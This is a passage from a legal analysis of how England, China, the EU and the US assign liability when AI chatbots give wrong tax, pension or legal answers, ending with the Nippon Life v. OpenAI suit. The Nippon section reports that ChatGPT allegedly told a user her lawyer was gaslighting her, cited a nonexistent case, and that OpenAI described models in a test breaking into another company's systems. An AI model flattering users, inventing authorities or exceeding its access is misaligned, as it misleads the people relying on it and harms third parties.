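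The taskforce's January 2026 draft took a similar approach. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* explains that a developer would generally owe a duty only if it knew that someone was likely to act on the advice for a known purpose. A developer of a general-purpose model who is unaware of a particular use is therefore much less exposed to liability than a company that builds a tool for one job. But the developer need not know the individual user, because a duty can extend to a group such as visitors to a website. Whether a user's reliance was reasonable would depend on how the company marketed the tool, whether it was for consumers or professionals, and what society expects of chatbots at the time. Courts would also look at the prompts, which can show how much the user understood.

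The final statement says that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. This protects a developer whose model a third party builds into a product. It helps much less when the developer also runs the chatbot, since it can hardly claim that questions about tax or pensions were unforeseeable. But English law has not settled whether a company that expects such questions thereby accepts responsibility for the answers.

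The taskforce suggests that a developer that has actively issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care, which could discourage developers from issuing such updates. A&O Shearman acknowledge this perverse incentive but doubt that it will matter much, because ignoring a known fault makes both a loss and a finding of carelessness more likely. In the German case, too, the clinic's repair of its chatbot counted as evidence that it had been in control.

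### Carelessness, cause and shared blame

If a duty exists, the taskforce would look for carelessness in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. Besides a false sentence, the user would have to point to something like releasing the system without testing it on common money questions, or failing to act on repeated complaints about the same error.

She must then prove that the carelessness caused her loss, which is difficult when the model's workings are opaque. The taskforce suggests experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. If the company did not keep records it should have kept, the court could draw inferences against it. Robolawyer's *Liability for harms caused by AI draft statement* (2026) traces this idea in the draft to an older case against a steamship company. In that case, judges treated the claimant's evidence generously because the employer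 had kept no proper records.

In *Fairchild*, an asbestos case where causation was impossible to prove, the English courts held it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk of disease. Courts have not yet applied that rule outside personal injury. The final statement adds material contribution, which applies when several wrongdoers together cause one harm that none of them would have caused alone. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two plants, one of them run by AI, whose combined waste pushes a river's pollution over a threshold. Material contribution does not fit a case where a single provider gives a single wrong answer.

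Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A developer is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its system's autonomy broke the chain of causation between its own carelessness and the loss. Providers that warn users about wrong answers cannot easily claim that such answers were unforeseeable.

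The user's own conduct can reduce her damages. The taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists. Someone who believed a false tax rule had no such knowledge, so a fairer question is how much checking a court could expect from her. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin identify checking the output as one of the main considerations. Reductions can be large, as in the *Manchester* case, where the building society lost half its damages because it was partly responsible for the loss.

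### Professionals who use AI, or fail to

Most of these obstacles disappear when a solicitor or accountant passes on the wrong answer, because the professional already owes the client a duty. The taskforce advises professionals to investigate a tool before using it on client work, understand it well enough to explain it in broad terms, keep confidential material out of insecure systems and supervise the output. Telling the client about the AI may be necessary but does not excuse a bad result. According to DAC Beachcroft, the taskforce illustrates the danger with a barrister whose AI tool invents legal authorities.

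Checking is harder where the professional cannot see how the tool reached its result. HSF Kramer report that, under the draft, a court in such cases might accept that there are limits to the checks a professional can reasonably make, or decide that the professional should not have used AI for the task at all.

A professional may also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of an auditor who has too many similar transactions for any human to review and fails to use a system that would have helped detect fraud. The test is what a competent member of the profession would have done. A client will therefore struggle to win such a claim before the tool has become normal in that kind of work, but a firm's duty can change without any change in the law.

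### One pension answer under both tests

Suppose a woman of 60 in England earns £40,000 a year and has £80,000 in a pension. She asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she can withdraw it all, and the chatbot answers that the whole sum is tax-free. Only a quarter is tax-free, and the other £60,000 counts as income. She withdraws everything in one tax year, which pushes most of the £60,000 into the 40 per cent band, and pays about £21,900 in tax on it. If she had known the rule, she would have withdrawn the taxable part at £10,000 a year over six years and paid £12,000, assuming tax rates stayed the same. Her loss is the difference of about £9,900, since she would have owed the £12,000 anyway.

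If a court applied the Hangzhou duties, she would have a stronger case than Liang because she has a real loss and acted on the answer. The outcome would depend on the warning. A pension withdrawal seems to be a professional query that involves property, so a general label might not be enough. It is unclear whether "property safety" covers an avoidable tax bill, but 浙江法治报 describes this part of the duty as applying where major interests are at stake, and her tax bill would fit that description. If the provider had given a specific warning and used the usual search tools, she would probably lose.

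In England, her claim could fail at an earlier stage. The provider labels its answers as AI-generated and does not sell the chatbot as a pension adviser, so a judge might find that it neither made the statement nor assumed responsibility for it. Her best reply is that her prompt gave her age, her salary and her plan to withdraw the money, which made the purpose of the advice plain. But no English court has decided whether a company knows the contents of a prompt that, like hers, only its software has processed.

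Small changes to the facts can matter more than the choice of legal system:

| Change in the facts | Hangzhou duties | Taskforce's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The only warning is deep in the terms of use | Fault likely | Her reliance looks more reasonable, and the provider has done less to distance itself from the answer |
| The provider's tests showed this error before release, and it did nothing | Fault likely if other providers would have fixed it | Strong evidence of carelessness, but she still needs a duty of care |
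| The provider advertises the chatbot as a retirement planner | The reasons for leniency towards general-purpose chatbots weaken | An assumption of responsibility becomes much easier to show |
| Her pension company runs the chatbot on its own website | The pension company cannot easily call the answer random output | The pension company probably made the statement |
| Her pension company told her the correct tax before she confirmed the withdrawal | Causation probably fails | Causation fails, or she bears a large share of the loss |
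| Her accountant copied the answer into a letter | The ruling does not cover this | The accountant is probably liable for failing to check it |

### Can a user prove fault?

Defenders of fault-based liability stress that a provider cannot know what people will ask. Judge Xiao argues that each answer is a unique response to an open-ended instruction, and that strict liability at this stage could discourage innovation. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 浙江法治报 that making developers answer for the accuracy of everything their systems generate would be neither realistic nor reasonable, but that they cannot use this as an excuse to escape their duties. The standard for fault can also become stricter as the technology improves. If most chatbots look up tax rules before answering, a provider whose chatbot does not will fall below the standard.

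The argument from unpredictable questions is weaker than it seems, because a provider can predict the subject of a question even if it cannot predict the wording. For its chatbot test, Which? wrote 40 questions and marked the answers, and a provider can do the same for pensions on a much larger scale. The standard of average market reliability also has a weakness, because no provider is at fault if every chatbot gets the same rule wrong.

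The more serious objection is about proof. "It needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", said Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, in CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). The company holds the test results, the complaints and the reasons for releasing a model. The taskforce's remedies help most when records are missing, and less when the records exist but the user cannot afford to obtain them or hire someone to interpret them.

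In England, the woman's £9,900 pension claim would normally go to the small claims track, for disputes worth up to £10,000. The ordinary rules on disclosing documents do not apply there, she would need the court's permission to use an expert, and she could not usually recover her lawyer's fees even if she won. The simulations the taskforce has in mind would cost far more than she had lost. Counsel similarly doubts that any individual would find it worthwhile to sue OpenAI over a negligent misstatement.

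Lawmakers could ease this burden while keeping fault as the basis of liability. The second paragraph of Article 1165 allows a Chinese statute to presume fault and leave the defendant to disprove it, but the Hangzhou court applied the first paragraph, which contains no such presumption. The company in Liang's case still produced evidence of its safeguards. If the law required every provider to do so, a user would have to prove only what the chatbot told her, that she relied on it, and what loss it caused. But providers would then have to justify their testing even in claims as weak as Liang's.

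## The European Union's new product liability law and lost money

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives claimants much of the help with proof that the woman with the pension lacked, but only in cases about defective products. It keeps product liability strict and extends it to software, including AI, but still offers very little to someone who has only lost money.

The Directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give the date as "after 9 December" because the original text did. Under that wording, neither the old law nor the new one would have covered a product released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed the date.

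A chatbot launched years earlier may still come under the new rules. According to the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting it, a product that is substantially modified by an update or continued learning counts as newly released. Replacing the chatbot's underlying model might qualify, but a routine fix would not.

Users can normally enforce a directive against a company only through national law, and not every country will have passed its law by the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*),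 and the law appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. At least four of the 27 member states have passed their laws. In the others, once the deadline has passed, courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

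### When a chatbot is a product

Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's own device or in the cloud, but services as such remain outside the Directive. This distinction is hard to apply to chatbots, and the Hangzhou court treated a general-purpose chatbot as a service under Chinese law. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is mainly using the software. It is a product if the provider makes it available to customers as a tool, but the provider is supplying a service if it uses the software to deliver something else to them. The institute, an independent body of legal scholars and practitioners, thinks a companion chatbot is clearly a product. A general-purpose chatbot probably is too, since the user decides what to ask it and what to do with the answer.

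An online tax adviser who runs a client's figures through software and sends back a report looks more like a service provider, but might still be liable as the software's manufacturer if they developed it. The institute bases this on *Veedfald* (2001), in which one hospital made a defective fluid and another, run by the same authority, used it in treatment. The institute accepts that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, may not extend that reasoning to software that is hard to separate from the service around it.

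The Directive defines "manufacturer" broadly to include the developer of the software and any company that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on a product. A bank that offers customers a chatbot under its own brand could therefore be a manufacturer even if it wrote none of the code. The developer of the model inside that chatbot can also be liable if the model is a defective component. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU. Providers of free chatbots are covered too, because the Directive applies to any product supplied in the course of a commercial activity. It exempts open-source software only when someone develops or supplies it outside such an activity.

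### Defects, warnings and evidence

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

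Disclaimers protect manufacturers much less under the Directive than in negligence. According to its recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and the Directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability by contract. In the Hangzhou case, by contrast, on-screen notices were an important part of the company's successful defence. A manufacturer has a defence under the Directive if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A court may also reduce a careless user's damages.

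The rules on evidence would make the biggest practical difference. A claimant who presents enough to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order can cover documents that do not exist yet, so a company might have to compile scattered test results into a summary the claimant can follow. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

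The court makes the same presumption if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of damage. A claimant who faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. In an AI case, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption easier to obtain there but may also conflict with the Directive.

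### A €15,000 tax bill

Suppose a woman in Germany wants to sell a flat that she bought nine years ago and has always let to tenants. She asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she will owe tax on the profit, and it answers that the profit is tax-free after five years, when the real period is ten. She sells the flat and pays €15,000 in tax, which she could have avoided by waiting another year.

Her claim fails because her loss is not a type of damage that Article 6 compensates. The article covers "only" three types: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Her flat is undamaged, and she sold it for what it was worth.

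She might argue that the money in her bank account is also property and that the tax bill damaged it. Recital 24 rules this out because it states that pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability. A recital cannot override an article, but this one is consistent with Article 6, under which lost money is recoverable only when it results from a type of damage the article lists. The European Law Institute reads the rules the same way and gives the example of flawed investment software that reduces someone's financial assets.

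Even if lost money were added to the list, her claim might still fail. The test for a defect is about safety, which the recitals distinguish from fitness for use. A chatbot that gets tax periods wrong is a bad tool for tax questions, but few people would call it unsafe. She would also have to overcome recital 13, which states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. The provider would argue that a sentence about German tax is information, whatever software produced it.

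### Horseradish and generated answers

That argument draws on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), which concerned health advice in a newspaper. On 31 December 2016 the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and advised readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, although the reader had suffered the kind of physical injury that the old law covered.

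The Court reasoned that the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. The advice had nothing to do with how the newspaper was presented or used as an object, so an error in it could not make the newspaper defective. The judges left open liability on other grounds, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, accepts the result but not all of the Court's arguments.

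MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* predicts that AI companies will rely on *KRONE* because a model's output is information. The comparison is strongest when a chatbot reproduces something a person wrote, such as a paragraph from a tax guide, and much weaker when the chatbot composes the answer itself. A newspaper is the same object whether its health column is right or wrong, whereas a chatbot exists to produce answers, and a wrong answer comes from running the software. The examples in recital 13 (media files, e-books and source code) are all fixed content, and the same recital says that software can cause damage "through its execution".

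MLex adds that a court might treat a model as a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One official example is the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. Traffic data is information, so the EU cannot have meant to exclude all information. But because a navigation system guides a vehicle, a court could limit the example to information on which physical safety depends.

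The better view is that *KRONE* should not protect a provider whose chatbot generates the advice to leave horseradish on for three hours, but the Court of Justice has not yet decided the point. Its decision will matter a great deal to people physically injured by such advice. It cannot help the flat seller, because Article 6 excludes her loss whether or not the chatbot's answer is part of the product.

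### When bad advice causes covered damage

If the tax bill made her ill, part of her claim could qualify. The illness would have to be a medically recognised condition that affected her general health. The European Law Institute points out that anxiety below that level is not enough. She could then claim for treatment and for earnings lost because of the illness, but not for the €15,000 in tax, which the illness did not cause.

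A chatbot that can act on a user's files could also give rise to a claim if it loses private data, which the Directive covers. The table covers cases in which the claimant can prove a defect and show that it caused the damage.

| What the chatbot did | What the claimant could recover |
|---|---|
| Gave a wrong tax period, and the user paid €15,000 in avoidable tax | Nothing |
| Gave the same answer, and the tax bill led to diagnosed depression | Treatment costs and lost earnings, but not the tax |
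| Deleted a family's household accounts while preparing a tax return | The cost of restoring them, but usually nothing if a free backup exists |
| Deleted a freelancer's client accounts | Nothing, because the data had a professional use |
| Wrongly said that the law allows homeowners to install their own gas boilers, and the house burned down | The damage to the house, if *KRONE* does not apply |

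The institute identifies a potential obstacle to establishing causation whenever an AI system's output only prompted a human decision. The homeowner chose to install the boiler, and the flat seller's illness would have followed from her decision to sell. Member states' laws determine how much such a decision matters.

### The AI Liability Directive

Fault-based claims remain available under national law, and the EU once planned to make these easier too. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product liability reform. It would have let each country decide which losses count, so it might have been more useful to the flat seller, provided that German law recognised a claim for her loss.

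Under the proposal's two main provisions, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage, and would have presumed that the company had broken its duty of care if it refused. The legal category of high-risk systems includes those that assess creditworthiness, but would not normally include a general-purpose chatbot answering a tax question.

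The other part concerned causation. A claimant would first have had to show that the company had broken a duty intended to prevent the damage that occurred, and that the AI system's output had led to that damage. If the company's fault had probably influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that the fault caused it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found this link excessively difficult to prove. Someone selling a flat who could prove that the provider had carelessly skipped its tests on tax questions would not have needed to show exactly how this led to the answer "five years".

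Even this might not have helped her, because Recital 15 of the proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human then made the decision that caused the damage. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. That reasoning is unconvincing for chatbots, because the user would still have to connect a careless decision in the company's testing to one wrong sentence in the chatbot's answer. The exclusion makes more sense for a bank employee who consults a credit score than for a consumer with no expertise, but its plain wording covers both.

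The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the governments and the European Parliament to agree on it. Supporters of withdrawal thought the proposal premature, since neither the AI Act nor the new product liability rules had yet taken full effect. They also objected to giving companies another set of rules to follow on top of those two. Axel Voss, the Parliament's lead negotiator on the file, argued that withdrawal would leave companies and victims facing different rules in every member state and would mainly benefit large technology companies.

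Voss was right that the product liability rules cannot replace the abandoned AI Liability Directive, because they exclude lost money and discrimination. But the directive would have done little to fill that gap for users of general-purpose chatbots. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, had already called the Commission's two proposals a "half-hearted approach". The European Law Institute notes that a negligence claim under national law may still rest on a company's breach of the AI Act. If so, claimants could still rely on duties in the Act, but without the easier proof that the directive would have given them.

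### England's older rules

The English law on defective products, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, implemented the EU's 1985 directive and remains in force after Brexit. It imposes strict liability for death, personal injury and damage to private property. If the flat seller's tax bill had arisen in London, her claim under the Act would have failed for the same reason as in Germany. It might also have failed because the Act defines a product as "goods or electricity", and the courts have not settled whether that includes software supplied on its own.

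In 2025 the Law Commission took on a review of the Act, including whether it suits software and AI. It planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026, and any change would then need a final report and legislation. Bringing software within the Act would help people physically injured by AI systems. Parliament would also have to change the types of damage the Act covers to help the flat seller, a much bigger step that the EU declined to take.

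The United Kingdom may have two sets of rules in the meantime. According to CMS, Northern Ireland must implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026. A user in Belfast could then have a clear right to sue over defective software while a user in London would not, although neither could recover a purely financial loss.

### Mushrooms, flight charts and American chatbots

American courts distinguished information from products long before *KRONE*. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and eaten wild mushrooms that left them needing liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that strict product liability applies to physical objects, not to the ideas in a book, partly because the threat of liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. It also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

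The court had to distinguish several cases in which other judges had treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for landing at Las Vegas contained correct data but showed it in two views that appeared to share a scale when they did not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart maker was liable even though the dangerous landing procedure came from the government. The *Winter* judges compared such charts to a compass, because pilots use them directly as technical tools, and compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They also suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might count as a product.

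A chatbot resembles a chart when a user enters figures and acts on the result, and a book when it explains tax law in general terms. The flat seller's question falls somewhere between these, because she wanted a rule applied to her own sale.

A federal judge in Florida considered the distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. According to Rödl's *Product liability and AI in Italy*, she mainly alleged that the product was defective, without adequate safeguards for minors or appropriate warnings. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions within it. This was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

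Conway's distinction helps claimants who can identify a design fault, such as missing age checks. A user who received a wrong tax answer would have to blame a fault such as the lack of a search function, or a design that made guesses sound certain. DLA Piper reported in June 2026 that lawsuits against AI companies rely mainly on product liability. The European Law Institute's examples, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, concern suicide and psychological harm.

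In the United States, the economic loss rule generally bars product liability claims for purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), ships' turbines malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The Supreme Court held that the companies chartering the ships could not recover their repair costs and lost income through product liability, because contract law exists to protect buyers who get less than they bargained for. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states apply a similar rule, with varying exceptions. These often include negligent misrepresentation, so a user who lost money may do better by claiming that the AI's statement was negligent than that its design was defective. The rule would also be an obstacle to Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI if it were read as a design-defect claim, since the insurer's loss consists of legal costs.

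Congress could remove that obstacle by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, its definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would help someone in the flat seller's position more than the EU's Directive does. She would still need to prove that a defect caused her loss, and one wrong answer might not be enough. The European Law Institute listed the bill as pending in the Senate in June 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

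## An American insurer sues OpenAI for practising law without a licence

An American insurer is testing whether licensing law offers another route to compensation for a purely financial loss. On 4 March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in the federal court in Chicago, because a woman had used ChatGPT to revive a dispute that she and the insurer had settled. Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, helping the woman abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described the case as still pending on 9 October, and no ruling had appeared by early December, so most of the facts are still only the insurer's allegations.

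### A settled claim and a second opinion

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which bought disability cover for its staff from Nippon Life. Some reports wrongly describe her as a former employee of the insurer. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) says it began paying her benefits in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in November 2021 because it no longer considered her disabled under the policy. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her a sum, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

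A year later she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents, and that she wanted to reopen it. He replied on 7 January 2025 that she had signed a release and that the case was over for good. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and began to represent herself with ChatGPT's help.

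On 22 January she filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. The motion relied partly on a federal rule that lets a court set aside a judgment because of an opponent's misconduct, but it alleged misconduct by her own lawyers, who she said had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion on 13 February, finding that the settlement was valid and that her "second thoughts" were no reason to undo it. She had filed a new suit against two other companies on 12 February, and in March she added Nippon as a defendant.

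Sources count her filings differently. Law360's *Insurer* (2026) gives "more than 60" court documents, and Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) gives "at least 58 to 66". The complaint lists more, with 30 papers in the old case after the motion to reopen and 57 in the new suit, not double-counting a document that appears on two lists.

Nippon's inference that ChatGPT wrote all the papers rests on their phrasing, their layout and small icons that also appear in ChatGPT's answers. One paper cited *Carr v. Gateway* with a reference at which no such decision exists. When someone asked ChatGPT about that case by name, it gave a summary with the same false reference. This suggests that ChatGPT was the source, but a question that names a case invites the chatbot to confirm that it exists. OpenAI's records of the chats would be much better evidence.

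Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a claimant. It also wants orders that would stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre with legal matters and from practising law in Illinois.

### Interference with the settlement

To win on interference with contract in Illinois, Nippon Life must prove a valid contract, OpenAI's knowledge of it, an intentional and unjustified inducement to break it, a resulting breach and a loss. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre had described it to ChatGPT. It says ChatGPT induced the breach by giving her legal arguments and a finished motion, and that OpenAI had programmed the chatbot to keep users engaged.

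OpenAI replies that ChatGPT predicts likely words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the claim requires. Nippon answers that it has sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. Kalish reports that Nippon argues OpenAI showed its own intent through the way it trained the model, and learned of the chats through its monitoring systems. The parties also disagree about whether software can have intent. Nippon cites legal scholars who find signs of intent in AI agents that persist and adapt without human correction, while OpenAI says that intent would require the system to desire the outcome. Nippon later pointed to OpenAI's account of a test in which models broke into another company's systems, which described the models as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

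Whether ChatGPT can have intentions may matter less than the attention it gets in the briefs suggests, because even if ChatGPT could intend a breach, a court would still need a reason to attribute that intent to OpenAI. The more ordinary question is whether anyone at the company knew about this settlement and wanted Dela Torre to break it, and the complaint identifies no such person. Nippon compares OpenAI with the maker of a program that played an online game for its users in breach of the game's terms. But that program was made for automated play, whereas undoing settlements is a tiny part of what people do with ChatGPT.

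The timing is also a problem for Nippon, because Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening the case on 3 January, several days before she allegedly consulted ChatGPT about it. Nippon's own complaint describes ChatGPT as reinforcing a wish she already had. Reinforcing that wish could still count as inducement if she would otherwise have accepted her lawyer's answer, but Nippon would have to prove that she would have.

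### Helping someone to abuse the courts

Abuse of process means using a legal procedure for a purpose it was not designed to serve. Illinois law requires an ulterior motive and an act that would be improper in the normal conduct of a case. Nippon alleges that Dela Torre wanted revenge. It says she served a subpoena in the dismissed case that gave it five days to hand over surveillance records and confidential legal communications. When its lawyer got extra time after an accident, she asked the court to make him prove his injuries.

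Nippon Life argues that OpenAI shares the blame because a person with painful hands and no legal training could not have produced so many documents alone. That may well be true, but the complaint attributes the anger only to Dela Torre and does not allege that anyone at OpenAI shared her motive. The four decisions it cites for holding helpers liable come from South Carolina, New Mexico, North Carolina and a federal appeals court in New York, not Illinois.

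In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT could knowingly aid anyone. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* also quotes its argument that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that it was for the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate. In July OpenAI added that Nippon should pursue Dela Torre rather than the tool she used, and that litigation privilege bars the claims, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026). Litigation privilege protects people from being sued over what they say and file in court. It is not obvious that it should also protect a company that was not a party to the case, but if Dela Torre's filings are privileged, a court may hesitate to hold someone else liable for them.

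The law firm Houston Harbaugh, in *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith*, asks why an insurer would sue the software company when judges can already penalise litigants for baseless filings. Nippon answers that the conduct originated with OpenAI. It probably also has a financial reason, since Dela Torre has described herself in court as impoverished and a penalty against her might never cover $300,000. Nippon had also begun an arbitration against her.

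### How American licensing rules work

Nippon's third claim is the unauthorized practice of law. Pierga (2026) notes in *GPT, Esquire* that every American jurisdiction limits legal practice to lawyers admitted there. Each state sets its own rules, so an Illinois licence alone doesn't allow a lawyer to open an office in New York, and the same chatbot answer may be lawful in one state and forbidden in another.

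Definitions of practising law are often vague. In the decisions that Nippon Life cites, Illinois courts define it to include preparing court papers and, more broadly, advising clients or acting for them on any legal matter. Read literally, that definition covers an accountant who tells a client when a tax return is due.

People may always represent themselves, but this exemption does not cover those who help them. Kalish thinks that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help as ChatGPT would face an open-and-shut case. That seems too confident for informal conversation about a case, but drafting dozens of court papers for someone else is close to the core of what the rules forbid.

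American states have not always been so strict. An 1842 law in New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 did the same for every voter. But in *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a court paper signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the licensing law protected litigants from the ignorance of "pretenders". By the end of the century, companies were doing legal work without lawyers, which gave lawyers a commercial reason to want tighter rules as well as a protective one.

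Markovich (2026), in *UPL in the age of AI*, traces the same conflict from self-help books to the document service LegalZoom and then to generative AI. Three disputes along the way are useful for judging ChatGPT:

- In 1967 New York's highest court allowed Norman Dacey to go on selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, because a book for the general public does not advise any particular person.
- In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. The state legislature promptly exempted software that clearly warns users it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.
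- In 2011 a federal judge in Missouri let LegalZoom's customers take their claim towards trial. LegalZoom had done more than sell blank forms, because its software turned each customer's answers into a finished document. The case settled.

ChatGPT is much closer to LegalZoom than to Dacey's book, because it allegedly composed a motion from the facts of one woman's case. The Texas exemption shows how a legislature can protect such tools, but it has no effect in Illinois.

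### The statute that Nippon did not use

Nippon relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which bars any "person" from practising law or offering legal services without a licence from the state's Supreme Court. It argues that ChatGPT provides legal research, analysis, advice and drafting to anyone who asks, and that OpenAI's usage policies did not forbid tailored legal advice until October 2025.

OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a person and does not use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill", and that users agree not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. Kalish objects that OpenAI contradicts itself, because it praises ChatGPT in the same motion as a tool that improves access to justice. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, since a book of legal forms also helps people without practising law. The better objection is that the defendant is a company,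 whose status does not depend on whether its software is a person.

Another Illinois law, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services to customers, so OpenAI could hardly object that it was written for human beings. Kalish calls the Act the obvious fit, but Nippon did not plead it. Even under the Act, Nippon would have to show that OpenAI provides a legal service when its software answers a question, which is the hardest part under either law. If the judge dismisses the present claim, Nippon might ask for permission to add one under the 1917 Act.

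It is also unclear whether Nippon can get damages for unlicensed practice. The passage it quotes from the Attorney Act makes an offender guilty of contempt of court, and the complaint cites nothing in the Act that awards money to an opposing party in a lawsuit. Nippon also invokes the power of federal courts to discipline nonlawyers who practise before them, but that power belongs to the judge. States differ on private claims. Missouri, for example, lets customers recover three times what they paid an unlicensed provider, while New York's bill S7263 would leave enforcement to the attorney general, but neither model covers an opposing party who never bought the service.

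### Is this really a design problem?

Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes for a Stanford Law School blog, argues in *Designed to Cross* that Nippon has chosen the wrong kind of claim. He thinks a court should ask whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT without adequate controls, rather than whether ChatGPT practised law. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm. Kahana's alternative is a chatbot that always refuses to draw legal conclusions about a particular user's situation, tells users which courts and rules it has not considered, and passes an outside review before release.

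This approach has advantages. A judge would not need to extend a law about human lawyers to AI, and a disclaimer would not excuse a dangerous design. A ruling about missing controls would also apply to all users, so courts would not have to examine each conversation.

His follow-up, Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*, draws support from two verdicts against Meta in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, which led to $375 million in civil penalties. A day later, a California jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube for negligent design that had caused addiction and mental harm. But the California case involved personal injury, and the New Mexico case was a public enforcement action under a consumer law. Nippon is a private company that has lost only money, so the economic loss rule would be an obstacle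 to a similar claim. Its complaint doesn't include a product liability claim, although one of its later briefs uses the idea that a maker is responsible for its tool.

Kahana's version of events also differs from the complaint in ways that weaken his argument. He dates OpenAI's change of policy to October 2024, which would mean the company recognised the risk and responded inadequately before harming Nippon. According to the complaint, the change came on 29 October 2025, months after most of the events it describes. Kahana also writes that the complaint attributes Dela Torre's trust in ChatGPT to OpenAI's marketing of the chatbot's bar exam result. The complaint mentions the result but does not allege that she saw an advertisement about it.

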